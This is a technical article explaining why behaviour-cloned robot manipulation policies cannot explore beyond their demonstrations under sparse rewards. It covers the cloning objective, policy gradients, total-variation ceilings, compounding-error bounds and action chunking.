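# Exploration limits of behaviour-cloned robot policies in sparse-reward manipulation

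## Behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning and sparse rewards

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a robot by imitation. A person performs a task many times by operating the robot, while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the commands it receives. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the sensor readings, and after training it controls the robot on its own. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot makes its own attempts, a reward signal scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Robotics laboratories often clone a controller from demonstrations and then improve it with RL. If the demonstrations lack something the task requires, cloning alone gives the robot no way to search for the missing behaviour. RL does search, but if the only reward is for finishing the whole task, the robot can search for a long time without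 earning any reward.

### A hand, a ball and a target

One simulated task can introduce most of the vocabulary. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. This is one of four tasks for the simulated Adroit hand that are now a common benchmark. Each attempt starts with the ball and the target in new random places and succeeds when the ball comes within a set distance of the target.

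The *state*, s, is the situation at one moment, which here means the joint angles of the hand and the positions and orientations of the ball and the target. The *action*, a, is the command for that moment, a desired position for every joint. A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H, is the maximum number of steps in an episode. A physical robot usually has camera images rather than exact ball positions, so many papers use o, for observation, instead of s.

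Rewards are numbers that the robot receives along the way, and the *return* is their sum over an episode. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, write the quantity to maximise as the expected return of a policy:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ]

Many RL algorithms also multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that early success counts more than late success. If the reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and success ends the episode, then J(π) without discounting is the probability that the hand gets the ball to the target in time.

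### What a clone learns from demonstrations

Let D be the set of recorded state–action pairs. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that makes those recordings most probable:

maximise over π: Σ log π(a|s), summed over all pairs (s, a) in D

For each pair, the training program takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy currently gives to the demonstrator's action and adds it to the total. It then adjusts the network to raise the total. The logarithm penalises low probabilities heavily. Giving a recorded action probability 0.01 instead of 0.5 lowers the total by 3.9.

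Suppose the recordings contain the same state ten times, and the demonstrator reached for the ball from above nine times and from the side once. If p is the probability of reaching from above, the log-likelihood of these actions is 9 log p + log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.9, so the best clone by this measure copies the observed frequencies. With continuous joint positions, no state recurs exactly, and the network has to interpolate between similar ones. In a simpler and older version, the network outputs a single action, and training minimises the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. This is the same objective if demonstrators' actions scatter around one best action with a fixed Gaussian spread.

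The behaviour-cloning loss has no term for whether the ball reached the target. Success matters only before training, when someone chooses which recordings to keep. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore remark that pure imitation methods lack "a notion of task performance".

The recordings mostly come from *teleoperation*, in which a person moves and software copies the movement to the robot. For the ball task, Rajeswaran and colleagues had the operator work in virtual reality, using a glove that sensed the fingers, a tracker for the base of the hand and a headset that showed the scene in depth. They gathered 25 successful demonstrations and added a little noise to the motor commands to make the clone less sensitive to drifting off the demonstrated path. Because a robot hand differs from a human one in size and joints, software has to translate between them, which roboticists call retargeting.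 The system in *DexJoCo* (2026) does this with a glove, wrist tracking and a learned map from the operator's fingertip positions to the robot's joint angles, using about $2,300 of equipment.

Robotic hands are hard to teleoperate. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, attributes the long scarcity of data to how slow it is to steer 20 joints without force feedback. Exoskeletons can send forces back to the operator, but according to *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), people often cannot coordinate several fingers precisely around an object through such a device, so their demonstrations are inconsistent. Partly for these reasons, Pei reports, data collection has moved towards recording people directly, with gloves, exoskeletons worn without a robot, and first-person video.

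The recordings mainly show competent people succeeding, whatever device is used. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* that the recordings include some mistakes and recoveries, but only for difficulties that happened to arise during collection.

### How current clones produce actions

If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs one average action will steer the robot straight into the obstacle. Most current cloned policies are instead *generative* models, which can represent several distinct options, just as an image generator can produce many pictures for one caption.

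*Flow* models are a common choice, and *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe. In training, the program blends a demonstrated action a with a random vector z of the same dimension to get t·a + (1 − t)·z, where t is picked at random between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, t and the state, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. At run time, the robot's computer draws a fresh z and follows the predicted direction in small steps (nine in most of the paper's experiments) until t reaches 1 and the result is an action. *Diffusion* models, also popular, likewise turn noise into an action by repeated refinement.

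Once the noise z is drawn, the rest of the computation is deterministic, so the same state and noise always give the same action. Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, therefore write such a clone as π(s, z). One exception is the method in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which starts from the robot's recent actions instead of from noise.

Current behaviour-cloned policies rarely predict one action at a time. They predict a short sequence called an *action chunk*, and the robot executes all or part of it before the network processes a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot-policy training effort since 2023 has used chunks. The reasons for their success are still under study, but if a held object slips in the middle of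 a chunk, the robot continues with the old plan until the next prediction.

The largest clones are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which start from a network already trained on images and text and learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters, including 860 million in a flow-based "action expert" that generates the chunks. Its stated objective is the log-probability sum from above, with chunks in place of single actions, although a flow model maximises only an approximate lower bound on that sum. The training data include human demonstrations, failed episodes and the attempts of earlier policies, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes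 that other VLAs divide the range of possible movements into discrete tokens and predict those, much as a language model predicts words. The randomness in these models comes from sampling among the tokens.

*CogACT2* (2026), a VLA that predicts 30 actions at once, learned from far more than 25 demonstrations: about 2.5 million real and simulated episodes, totalling 9,844 hours.

### What reinforcement learning adds

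In RL, the training data come from the policy's own episodes. The hand reaches for the ball, knocks it away and reaches again, and the computer stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Training can make an action more likely if it leads to reward, even if no demonstrator ever took it, and can make demonstrated actions less likely. RL can also reuse demonstrations as extra data. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws half of every training batch from them.

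Many RL methods learn a *value function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then continuing with the policy. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. In the ball task, with a reward of 1 at the target and γ = 0.99, an action that leads to certain success ten steps later has value 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, and one that leads to it a hundred steps later has value 0.37. To learn these values from experience, Ankile and colleagues compare the network's estimate for each stored step with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference. This spreads value backwards from the moment of success to the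 movements that led there. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimated value.

A clone's π(a|s) can be high for an action whose value Q(s, a) is low, and vice versa. A clumsy grip may have probability 0.9 in the clone because the demonstrator used it nine times in ten, but a low value because the ball usually slips out.

RL need not rewrite the clone to make use of this. A *residual policy* is a second, smaller network whose output is a correction to the clone's action:

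a = a_base + a_residual

Ankile and colleagues freeze the clone and train only a residual network that corrects its actions. This network receives the state and the clone's proposed action, and the value function scores the sum of that action and the correction. If the clone's fingers close a centimetre to the left of the ball, the residual network can learn to move them a centimetre to the right. Keeping the correction small keeps the robot near behaviour a person has demonstrated, which matters on expensive hardware. Sun and Song use the same construction but correct whole chunks, and they give the residual network the clone's noise z so that each correction fits the chunk it modifies.

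### Sparse and shaped rewards

A *sparse reward* depends only on whether the robot has completed the whole task. In the ball task, the reward is 1 when the ball is within the set distance of the target and 0 otherwise, so an episode in which the hand lifts the ball and drops it just short of the target gets the same total reward as one in which the hand never moves. A *shaped reward* also gives credit for partial progress. The robot gets a small reward for bringing the palm near the ball, a larger one for lifting it, and still more as the ball gets closer to the target.

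Reward shaping makes learning easier, but someone has to design it for each task. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that existing RL algorithms could solve their hand tasks from scratch only with significant manual effort in reward shaping, and that the resulting policies moved in idiosyncratic ways and were not robust to changes. Outside a simulator, a shaped reward also requires a way to measure the robot's progress. A reward that only tests for completion is simpler to specify and harder to get wrong.

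Two widely used simulated suites score policies by whether they complete the task. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, whose five simulated tasks range from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it. The demonstrations come from one experienced operator or from six of mixed skill. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks with written instructions, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it, with 50 teleoperated demonstrations for each.

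### Variation, generalisation and exploration

A behaviour-cloned policy can act differently from one episode to the next, and it can succeed in a room that was not in its training data. Neither ability is exploration, because neither requires the robot to learn anything from an attempt.

Random variation comes from the draw of z and may be very small. Pan and colleagues ran flow clones with random noise, with the noise fixed at zero, and with the average of 64 sampled actions. Success rates on robomimic's wrench-hanging task were 80, 78 and 76 per cent, and two other tasks showed similarly small differences. If the clones had been choosing between distinct strategies, averaging should have made them fail. In a simulated kitchen where demonstrators did the chores in various orders, a regression policy with no noise produced about as many different orders as the flow model did. Small differences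 in what the robot observed were enough to change the order it followed. These were mostly policies for single tasks, and Pan and colleagues leave open how much more variety a clone trained on many tasks might have.

Generalisation means acting sensibly in states that the training data do not contain. Ai and colleagues report that the π0.7 model follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that are new to it. The model's mapping from images and words to actions carries over well to these rooms. A failed action does not change the mapping, so unless the policy's input includes some record of the failure, the policy will choose its next action from the same state with the same probabilities.

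*Exploration* is trying actions whose results are unknown and using those results to change later behaviour. Researchers use the word loosely. For instance, Sun and Song describe sampling z from a frozen clone as "structured exploration", though only the later RL update in their method uses the outcomes.

Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, illustrate the stricter sense with a robot that is told "hand me a cup" in a room with several cups. It should try one cup after another until it finds the one the person wants, without waving its arm at random or repeatedly picking up a cup it has already offered. Suppose there are two cups and a clone without memory reaches for the left-hand one 90 per cent of the time. If the person wants the right-hand cup, the clone needs ten attempts on average, whereas a robot that takes account of its first failure needs at most two.

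Extra randomness is a poor substitute for that memory. In one test on LIBERO, Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine gave each policy 15 attempts in a scene with several possible tasks, without telling it which task counted as success. Adding random noise to a cloned policy's actions raised its success rate. When they told the policy which task to do, the same noise lowered its success rate significantly, probably because it pushed the arm too far from the movements that had made the demonstrations succeed.

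## Why the cloning objective gives no reason to explore

Suppose a robot hand must move a small box onto a marked spot on a table. It can grip the box from the top, grip it from the side, or push it across the table without gripping it. Each attempt starts from the same state and consists of one choice among these three actions. The reward is 1 if the box ends up on the spot and 0 otherwise. The demonstrators mostly gripped the box from the top and never pushed it.

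| Action | Demonstrators' probability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grip from the top | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Grip from the side | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Push | 0 | 1.0 |

The demonstrators succeed 51% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51), while a robot that always pushed would never fail. These invented numbers illustrate how cloning handles a good action that nobody demonstrated.

### What the gradient contains

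A network has adjustable parameters θ, and training moves them along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For the log-probability sum, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = Σ ∇ log π_θ(a|s), summed over all recorded pairs (s, a) in D

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the recordings or the network, and none is a reward. If someone redefined the task so that the top grip always failed, the same recordings would produce an identical policy. The theoretical study *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds this into its definitions, where the data are trajectories without rewards and the demonstrator may be any policy, good or bad.

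In the box example, let the network hold one score per action and turn the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). The derivative of the objective with respect to the score of action a is then

n(a) − N·π(a)

where N is the number of demonstrations and n(a) is the number that used action a. Take 1,000 demonstrations with the expected 900 top grips and 100 side grips, and start the network at one third for each action. The derivatives are +567 for the top grip, −233 for the side grip and −333 for the push. The push goes down hardest, although it is the one action that always works. For any action with n(a) = 0 the derivative is never positive, whatever the current policy. No recording shows a push failing. Its probability falls only because probabilities sum to one and the recorded actions take up the room.

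A basic form of RL, the policy gradient, uses almost the same expression:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ]

Here the average is over episodes that the policy itself produces, and R is the return of each episode. In the box example, the derivative for the score of action a is π(a) times the difference between that action's success rate and the policy's average success rate. With the same equal starting probabilities, the average is 0.7, and the derivatives are about −0.07 for the top grip, −0.03 for the side grip and +0.10 for the push. Starting from the same network, cloning and RL therefore move the scores of the top grip and the push in opposite directions.

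Flow-based clones minimise a squared error instead of maximising a log-probability directly, but their training targets also come only from recorded actions and random noise.

Cloning is also appealing largely because it doesn't require exploration. Foster and colleagues list this among the reasons to prefer imitation to RL, because training without exploration needs less data and is often much more stable.

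### The optimum with unlimited data

More demonstrations do not change this. Write p(a|s) for the demonstrator's true probabilities. As recordings accumulate, the average of the objective in state s approaches

Σ p(a|s) log π(a|s) = Σ p(a|s) log p(a|s) − KL(p‖π)

The first term on the right does not depend on the clone. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/π) over actions. It is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so the best possible clone is the demonstrator's own action distribution. In the box example that means 0.9, 0.1 and 0, with a success rate of 51 per cent. A million further demonstrations would pin down the 0.9 and the 0.1 more precisely, and the perfect clone would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. (Discarding the failed recordings changes the distribution that the clone copies, but it is still copying.)

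Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded in 2017 that pure imitation cannot exceed the demonstrator's capabilities, because it takes no account of task performance. The box example suggests two amendments. First, the perfect clone falls short of those capabilities. The demonstrators could have succeeded 60 per cent of the time by always gripping from the side, but the clone copies their preference for the worse grip and so matches their average of 51 per cent. Second, the limit applies only to the perfect clone. An imperfect one can do better or worse than 51 per cent, and there are several known ways for a clone to outperform its demonstrator.

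The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a clone that outputs one average action can turn several valid grasps into an invalid one. In the box example, the hand would arrive at an angle between the top and the side that no demonstrator used. This behaviour is new, but it comes from averaging demonstrated actions, and training does not check whether it works.

### A ceiling on new behaviour

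Real manipulation takes hundreds of steps, so the argument has to cover whole episodes. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, set out the link. The probability that a policy produces a particular trajectory τ of states and actions is

P_π(τ) = P(s₁) · Π π(a_h|s_h) · P(s_{h+1}|s_h, a_h), with the product over all steps h

The factors P describe where episodes start and how the physical world responds, and are the same for every policy. In the logarithm of the trajectory's probability, only the terms log π(a_h|s_h) depend on the policy, and their sum over the recordings is the cloning objective. Fitting single actions by log-probability is therefore the same as fitting the demonstrator's distribution over entire trajectories.

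The *total variation distance* between two such distributions is the largest disagreement they have about the probability of any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over F of |P(F) − Q(F)|

An event F is any set of trajectories, such as all those in which the box leaves the table. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It follows at once that

P_clone(F) ≤ P_demonstrator(F) + TV(P_clone, P_demonstrator)

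The demonstrators have zero probability of succeeding by a strategy that none of them uses, so the clone's probability of doing so is at most its distance from them. If that distance is 0.02, the robot succeeds in a new way in at most 2 per cent of episodes, and better imitation lowers this limit. If no demonstrator pushes the box onto its spot, a clone that did so in 30 per cent of episodes would be at a distance of at least 0.3 from the demonstrators. It would be a poor imitation, and further successful cloning would remove the pushing.

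F can also be the event that the robot succeeds. With a sparse reward, this gives J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + TV. Theorists normally use the distance to show that a clone will not do much worse than its demonstrator. Cao and Xie, for instance, show that a clone's return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most H times the distance when each of H steps can give a reward of up to 1. With a single reward for finishing, the factor H disappears. Because the distance is symmetric, any such proof also limits how much better the clone can do.

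The ceiling can be loose. If a clone of the box demonstrators moved 0.02 of its probability from the top grip to the push, the inequality would allow a success rate of 53 per cent, but the actual rate would be 52 per cent, because half of those attempts would have succeeded with the top grip.

Foster and colleagues also show how fast the ceiling comes down. Suppose training chooses from a finite set of |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

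D_H² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D_H is the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between the two trajectory distributions, and with their definition it is never smaller than the total variation distance. For a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the total variation distance is at most about 0.18 after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.018 after 100,000. A neural network is not a list of a million policies, so these figures are only an illustration of the rate.

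### Why sampling from a clone is not exploration

A perfect clone of the box demonstrators grips from the side in one attempt out of ten. An observer could mistake this for experimentation, but the clone's action probabilities stay the same whatever the results. In sixty attempts, it makes about 54 top grips, 6 side grips and no pushes. A robot that was experimenting might instead try each action twenty times, get about 10 successes from the top grip, 12 from the side grip and 20 from the push, and then choose the push.

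The clone's randomness is also unrelated to what is unknown. The 10 per cent may come from one operator's habit, or from how the box lay during one afternoon of recording. A clone that saw nine top grips in ten demonstrations has the same spread as one that saw 900 in 1,000, although the smaller sample gives much less evidence about what demonstrators do. Wagenmaker and colleagues, in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, change the training so that the spread widens where demonstrations are few. Even then, the spread reflects uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do rather than about what would work.

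In practice, cloned policies often vary less than their demonstrators did. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot turns a T-shaped block by pushing it either clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained both directions equally often, yet in all ten training runs the finished policy could push almost exclusively in one direction. The preferred direction differed from run to run, so the geometry of the task was not the cause. Pan and colleagues sampled actions at deliberately ambiguous moments, including one where left and right were equivalent, and found a single cluster rather than distinct options. The actions with the highest estimated value were spread evenly through the cluster, so the variation between samples had little to do with the chance of success.

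Guo, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Self-Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how often the noise changes the outcome. They ran a cloned version of the VLA π0.5 in groups of eight attempts, with the same task and starting state within each group. The policy succeeded 84.4 per cent of the time, and in 62.5 per cent of the groups all eight attempts had the same result. If each attempt had independently had an 84.4 per cent chance of success, that would have happened in only about 26 per cent of groups. Some starting states were probably much easier than others. Still, in most groups, drawing new noise made no difference to whether the robot succeeded.

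Adding more noise does not necessarily help, because the network may remove it. In *StructRL*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disturbed a cloned VLA partway through the steps that turn noise into an action, mainly to widen the range of hand positions. The standard deviation of the position commands rose only from 0.10 to 0.11, whereas the same kind of disturbance added to the finished action raised it to 0.23. The remaining steps had been trained to produce actions like the demonstrated ones, and they moved the disturbed sample back towards those actions.

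In *Behavioral Exploration*, Wagenmaker and colleagues give a clone a memory of earlier attempts while keeping the cloning loss. Their network also receives the states from earlier episodes and a number measuring how much new ground the demonstrator's next movements cover relative to those states. Setting this number high at run time makes the policy favour demonstrated behaviour that it has not yet tried. They tested this on a real arm with two objects in front of it, counting a trial as a success if the arm touched both within five attempts. Their policy succeeded roughly 40 per cent more than an ordinary clone and needed two fewer attempts on average. Memory alone was not enough, since in their simulated tests an ordinary clone given past observations could do significantly worse than one without them.

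This is exploration in the strict sense, but only among actions that demonstrators take. Such a policy would switch from a top grip to a side grip on the box much sooner than an ordinary clone would, but it would still have no reason to push the box.

Random sampling does not guarantee lasting exploration even when outcomes feed back into training. *ExToken* (2026) describes RL on a VLA that started from a single demonstration. During training, the robot's trajectories grew steadily more alike and its success rate levelled off early.

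### What the derivation leaves open

The result about the perfect clone assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the state that the clone also sees. Human demonstrators don't always meet this assumption. Suppose one operator always approaches the box from the left and releases with all fingers at once, while another approaches from the right and releases the thumb first. If the state at the moment of release does not show which way the hand came, a clone without memory will combine one operator's approach with the other's release in half of its episodes, though nobody demonstrated those combinations. The inequality still holds, but the distance in it no longer shrinks to zero, so the ceiling stays high. Some of the new combinations may even work well, but only by accident, since training does not test them.

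Operators also make slips, and a clone copies those too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a demonstrator who follows a good policy but at each step, with probability η, draws an action from a noise distribution instead. Cloning converges on the demonstrator's behaviour, including the slips. Matching the good policy requires a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows exactly how the slips arise. This is plausible because, with a slip in one step out of twenty, only about one 100-step episode in 170 contains no slips.

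Cloning can also go wrong when the operator sees or feels something that the robot's sensors miss. For example, demonstrators might grip heavy boxes from the side, while the clone's cameras cannot tell heavy boxes from light ones. The clone then grips from the side as often as the demonstrators did, but not reliably on the heavy boxes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows with worked examples that cloning can fall short of the demonstrator's performance when the clone and the demonstrator act on different information. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this.

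The derivation does not cover generalisation either. The objective determines the clone's behaviour only in states that demonstrators visit. In a new kitchen, the robot's behaviour depends on how the network generalises from the demonstrations, and it could differ from a demonstrator's by any amount. The robot might succeed there in a way that no one demonstrated, but it is not trained to do so.

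With little data, the network may hardly extend the pattern at all. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion clone on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between those places, the robot closely repeated one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. It also repeated a recorded movement when they showed it pictures of a cat or a dog. The researchers attribute the policy's apparent variety to slight randomness in which recording it retrieves, though they expect that much larger datasets may lead to real generalisation.

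Finally, demonstration data is always limited. Foster and colleagues show that the clone's shortfall in return shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, but in general only in proportion to 1/√n. Cao and Xie show that cutting continuous movements into discrete tokens, as some VLAs do, introduces an error that further demonstrations do not remove. Either kind of error can make a clone deviate from its demonstrator's behaviour. A few deviations may improve on that behaviour, but in a long task they are more likely to lead to unfamiliar states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot has to choose its next action from a scene absent from the demonstrations.

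## What happens when a clone leaves the demonstrated states

Cloned policies reach states that no demonstrator visited because they make mistakes. After a misaligned grasp, for instance, the clone's next prediction is likely to be a little worse because the scene is unfamiliar. The resulting action moves the hand further from the demonstrations, where the predictions are worse still. Roboticists call this growth of small errors *compounding error*.

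More demonstrations of the same kind may not help a clone that leaves the demonstrated states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) tested clones in two video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In a racing game, the clone steered a kart along a floating track that it could fall off. Extra laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position from which the demonstrator had never jumped.

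### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length, H. Their analysis assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. In the states the demonstrator visits, the clone chooses a different action with probability ε, averaged over the H steps.

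Until its first mistake, the clone is exactly where the demonstrator would be, so its error rate there is the one measured on demonstrations. The chance of at least one mistake in H steps is therefore at most εH. After a mistake, the clone may be in unfamiliar states, about which ε carries no information. At worst it never recovers and pays the full cost at every step, which adds at most H to the cost of the episode. Multiplying the two gives

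extra cost ≤ εH · H = εH²

With a mistake probability of ε = 0.001 per step and episodes of H = 50 steps, at most 5 per cent of episodes contain a mistake. The robot loses up to 50 steps in each of those, so it loses at most 2.5 steps per episode on average. If it recovered immediately after every mistake and lost only one step, the average would be εH, or 0.05 steps.

The figure of 2.5 arises only if all the mistakes come at the first step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sketches the case in which they are spread evenly across the steps. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The sum over all t is about 1.25, half the earlier figure, but it still roughly quadruples when the horizon doubles.

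With a sparse reward, an episode can lose at most the single reward of 1 for finishing, so the success rate drops by at most εH, where ε is the error rate per step and H is the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, that limit is 5 percentage points for a 50-step task and 50 for a 500-step task.

### What demonstrations alone can guarantee

The error rate itself depends on the number of demonstrations, n. Rajaraman and colleagues study tasks with a finite number of states, S, in which seeing the demonstrator act in one state reveals nothing about any other. Consider a state that the demonstrator reaches at a given step with probability p. All n recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that a new episode leads to this state and that no recording covers it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is largest when p is about 1/n, where it comes to about 0.37/n. Adding up the S states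 gives an error rate of order S/n, and the Ross and Bagnell bound becomes

gap to the demonstrator: of order H²S/n

Ignoring constants, a task with 1,000 states and 50 steps would need a million demonstrations to bring the gap down to 2.5.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no learning method can beat this rate in general. Ross and Bagnell's worst case had left that open, because a single recording would have been enough to train a perfect clone on their example. The new limit holds even if the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and the learner can practise for n episodes, asking for the right action in every state it visits. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude from this that without reward information, no method can in general get a better policy than plain cloning from the same recordings. If the learner also knows exactly how actions change the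 state, it can choose its actions in unseen states so that it visits each state about as often as the demonstrator did, which reduces the gap to order H^(3/2)·S/n or less.

Foster and colleagues obtained a more favourable result, in which the horizon need not appear. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list of policies that includes the demonstrator's, and each policy always takes the same action in a given state. If a wrong candidate would disagree with the demonstrator at least once in 2 per cent of episodes, each recording has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The probability that it matches all of 1,000 recordings is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion. Even among a million candidates, it is very unlikely that any policy this bad would match every recording. The disagreement rate is measured per episode, so the calculation is the same whether episodes last 50 steps or 5,000.

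For networks that output probabilities, and a demonstrator who is still perfectly consistent, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates and R is the largest possible return. With a sparse reward (R = 1), a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the clone's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's.

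The two results rest on different assumptions:

| | Rajaraman and colleagues | Foster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Can be different at every step | Typically one network for all steps |
| Reward | Up to 1 per step, so up to H | At most R in total |
| Prior knowledge of the demonstrator | None | The candidates include the demonstrator's policy |
| Gap | H²S/n | R · log\|Π\|/n |

If the policy can differ from step to step, a recording of a state at step 10 doesn't show what to do in the same state at step 40. The log of the number of candidate policies, log|Π|, then grows in proportion to H·S. With R = H, the formula of Foster and colleagues again gives H²S/n, apart from a factor that depends on the number of actions, so the two results are consistent.

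Robot policies nearly always use one network for all steps, which favours the more optimistic result. It is less certain that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, especially in long tasks. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated two-legged walker, the loss relative to the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the walk. When they trained a clone to close strings of brackets in the right order, the loss did grow, because longer strings require a more complicated policy. Long manipulation tasks are probably more like the bracket task, since they tend to require more skills than short ones.

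If the demonstrator's actions vary, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. No learning method can avoid this in general, according to the lower bounds collected in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025).

### Continuous actions

The argument about surviving candidates works only if the clone matches the demonstrator exactly in most episodes. That is feasible in a board game, but a joint angle is a real number, and a clone that should command 0.7312 radians may command 0.7309. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that a learner can estimate a curve of limited steepness to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still have practically no chance of predicting its exact value at a new point. A cloned robot is therefore slightly off at every step, and its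 success depends on whether these deviations die out or grow.

In one simplified example, a single number x measures the robot's deviation from the demonstrated path. At each step, the physics multiplies x by a fixed factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and the policy adds a correction. The demonstrator never strays, so x is always 0 in the recordings, and the sign of the factor cannot be inferred from them. If the clone's correction is k·x, the deviation is multiplied at each step by 1.1 + k in one case and −1.1 + k in the other. These two numbers are 2.2 apart, so for any k, at least one of them has size 1.1 or more. In that case, an error of 1 millimetre grows to at least 11.7 centimetres in 50 steps. A policy could determine the sign by trying one correction and observing the result, but a clone without memory cannot use that result in later steps.

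This toy system is unstable without control. The main theorem covers stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially whether or not the demonstrator is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks of this kind in which the clone's error in operation exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows at least like 1.05ᴴ, up to a cap; 1.05ᴴ is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem applies to smooth, memoryless policies whose randomness is the same in every state, however they were trained. In simulations of such a task, random commands did better than every learned policy, because the clones' own corrections caused the errors. One clone's error in operation rose during training even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

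For systems that are unstable without control, the factor can grow like 2ᴴ, and in the worst case no policy learned only from the demonstrator's recordings avoids this. These theorems prove that such tasks exist, but not that picking up a ball is one of them.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed two common practices that can prevent this exponential growth.

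Action chunks work if the robot is stable without feedback from the policy. During a chunk, the policy cannot amplify small deviations because it does not react to them, and the robot's stability damps them. If the chunks are long enough, the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, regardless of the length of the task. In robomimic's wrench-hanging task, executing somewhat longer chunks greatly raised success rates. Predicting a long sequence and executing only its first action was not enough.

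Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards them. In a simulated running robot that lacked this stability, action chunks performed very badly. Robot hands may meet the condition only partly, since position controllers can steady the fingers but not necessarily a ball resting on the fingertips.

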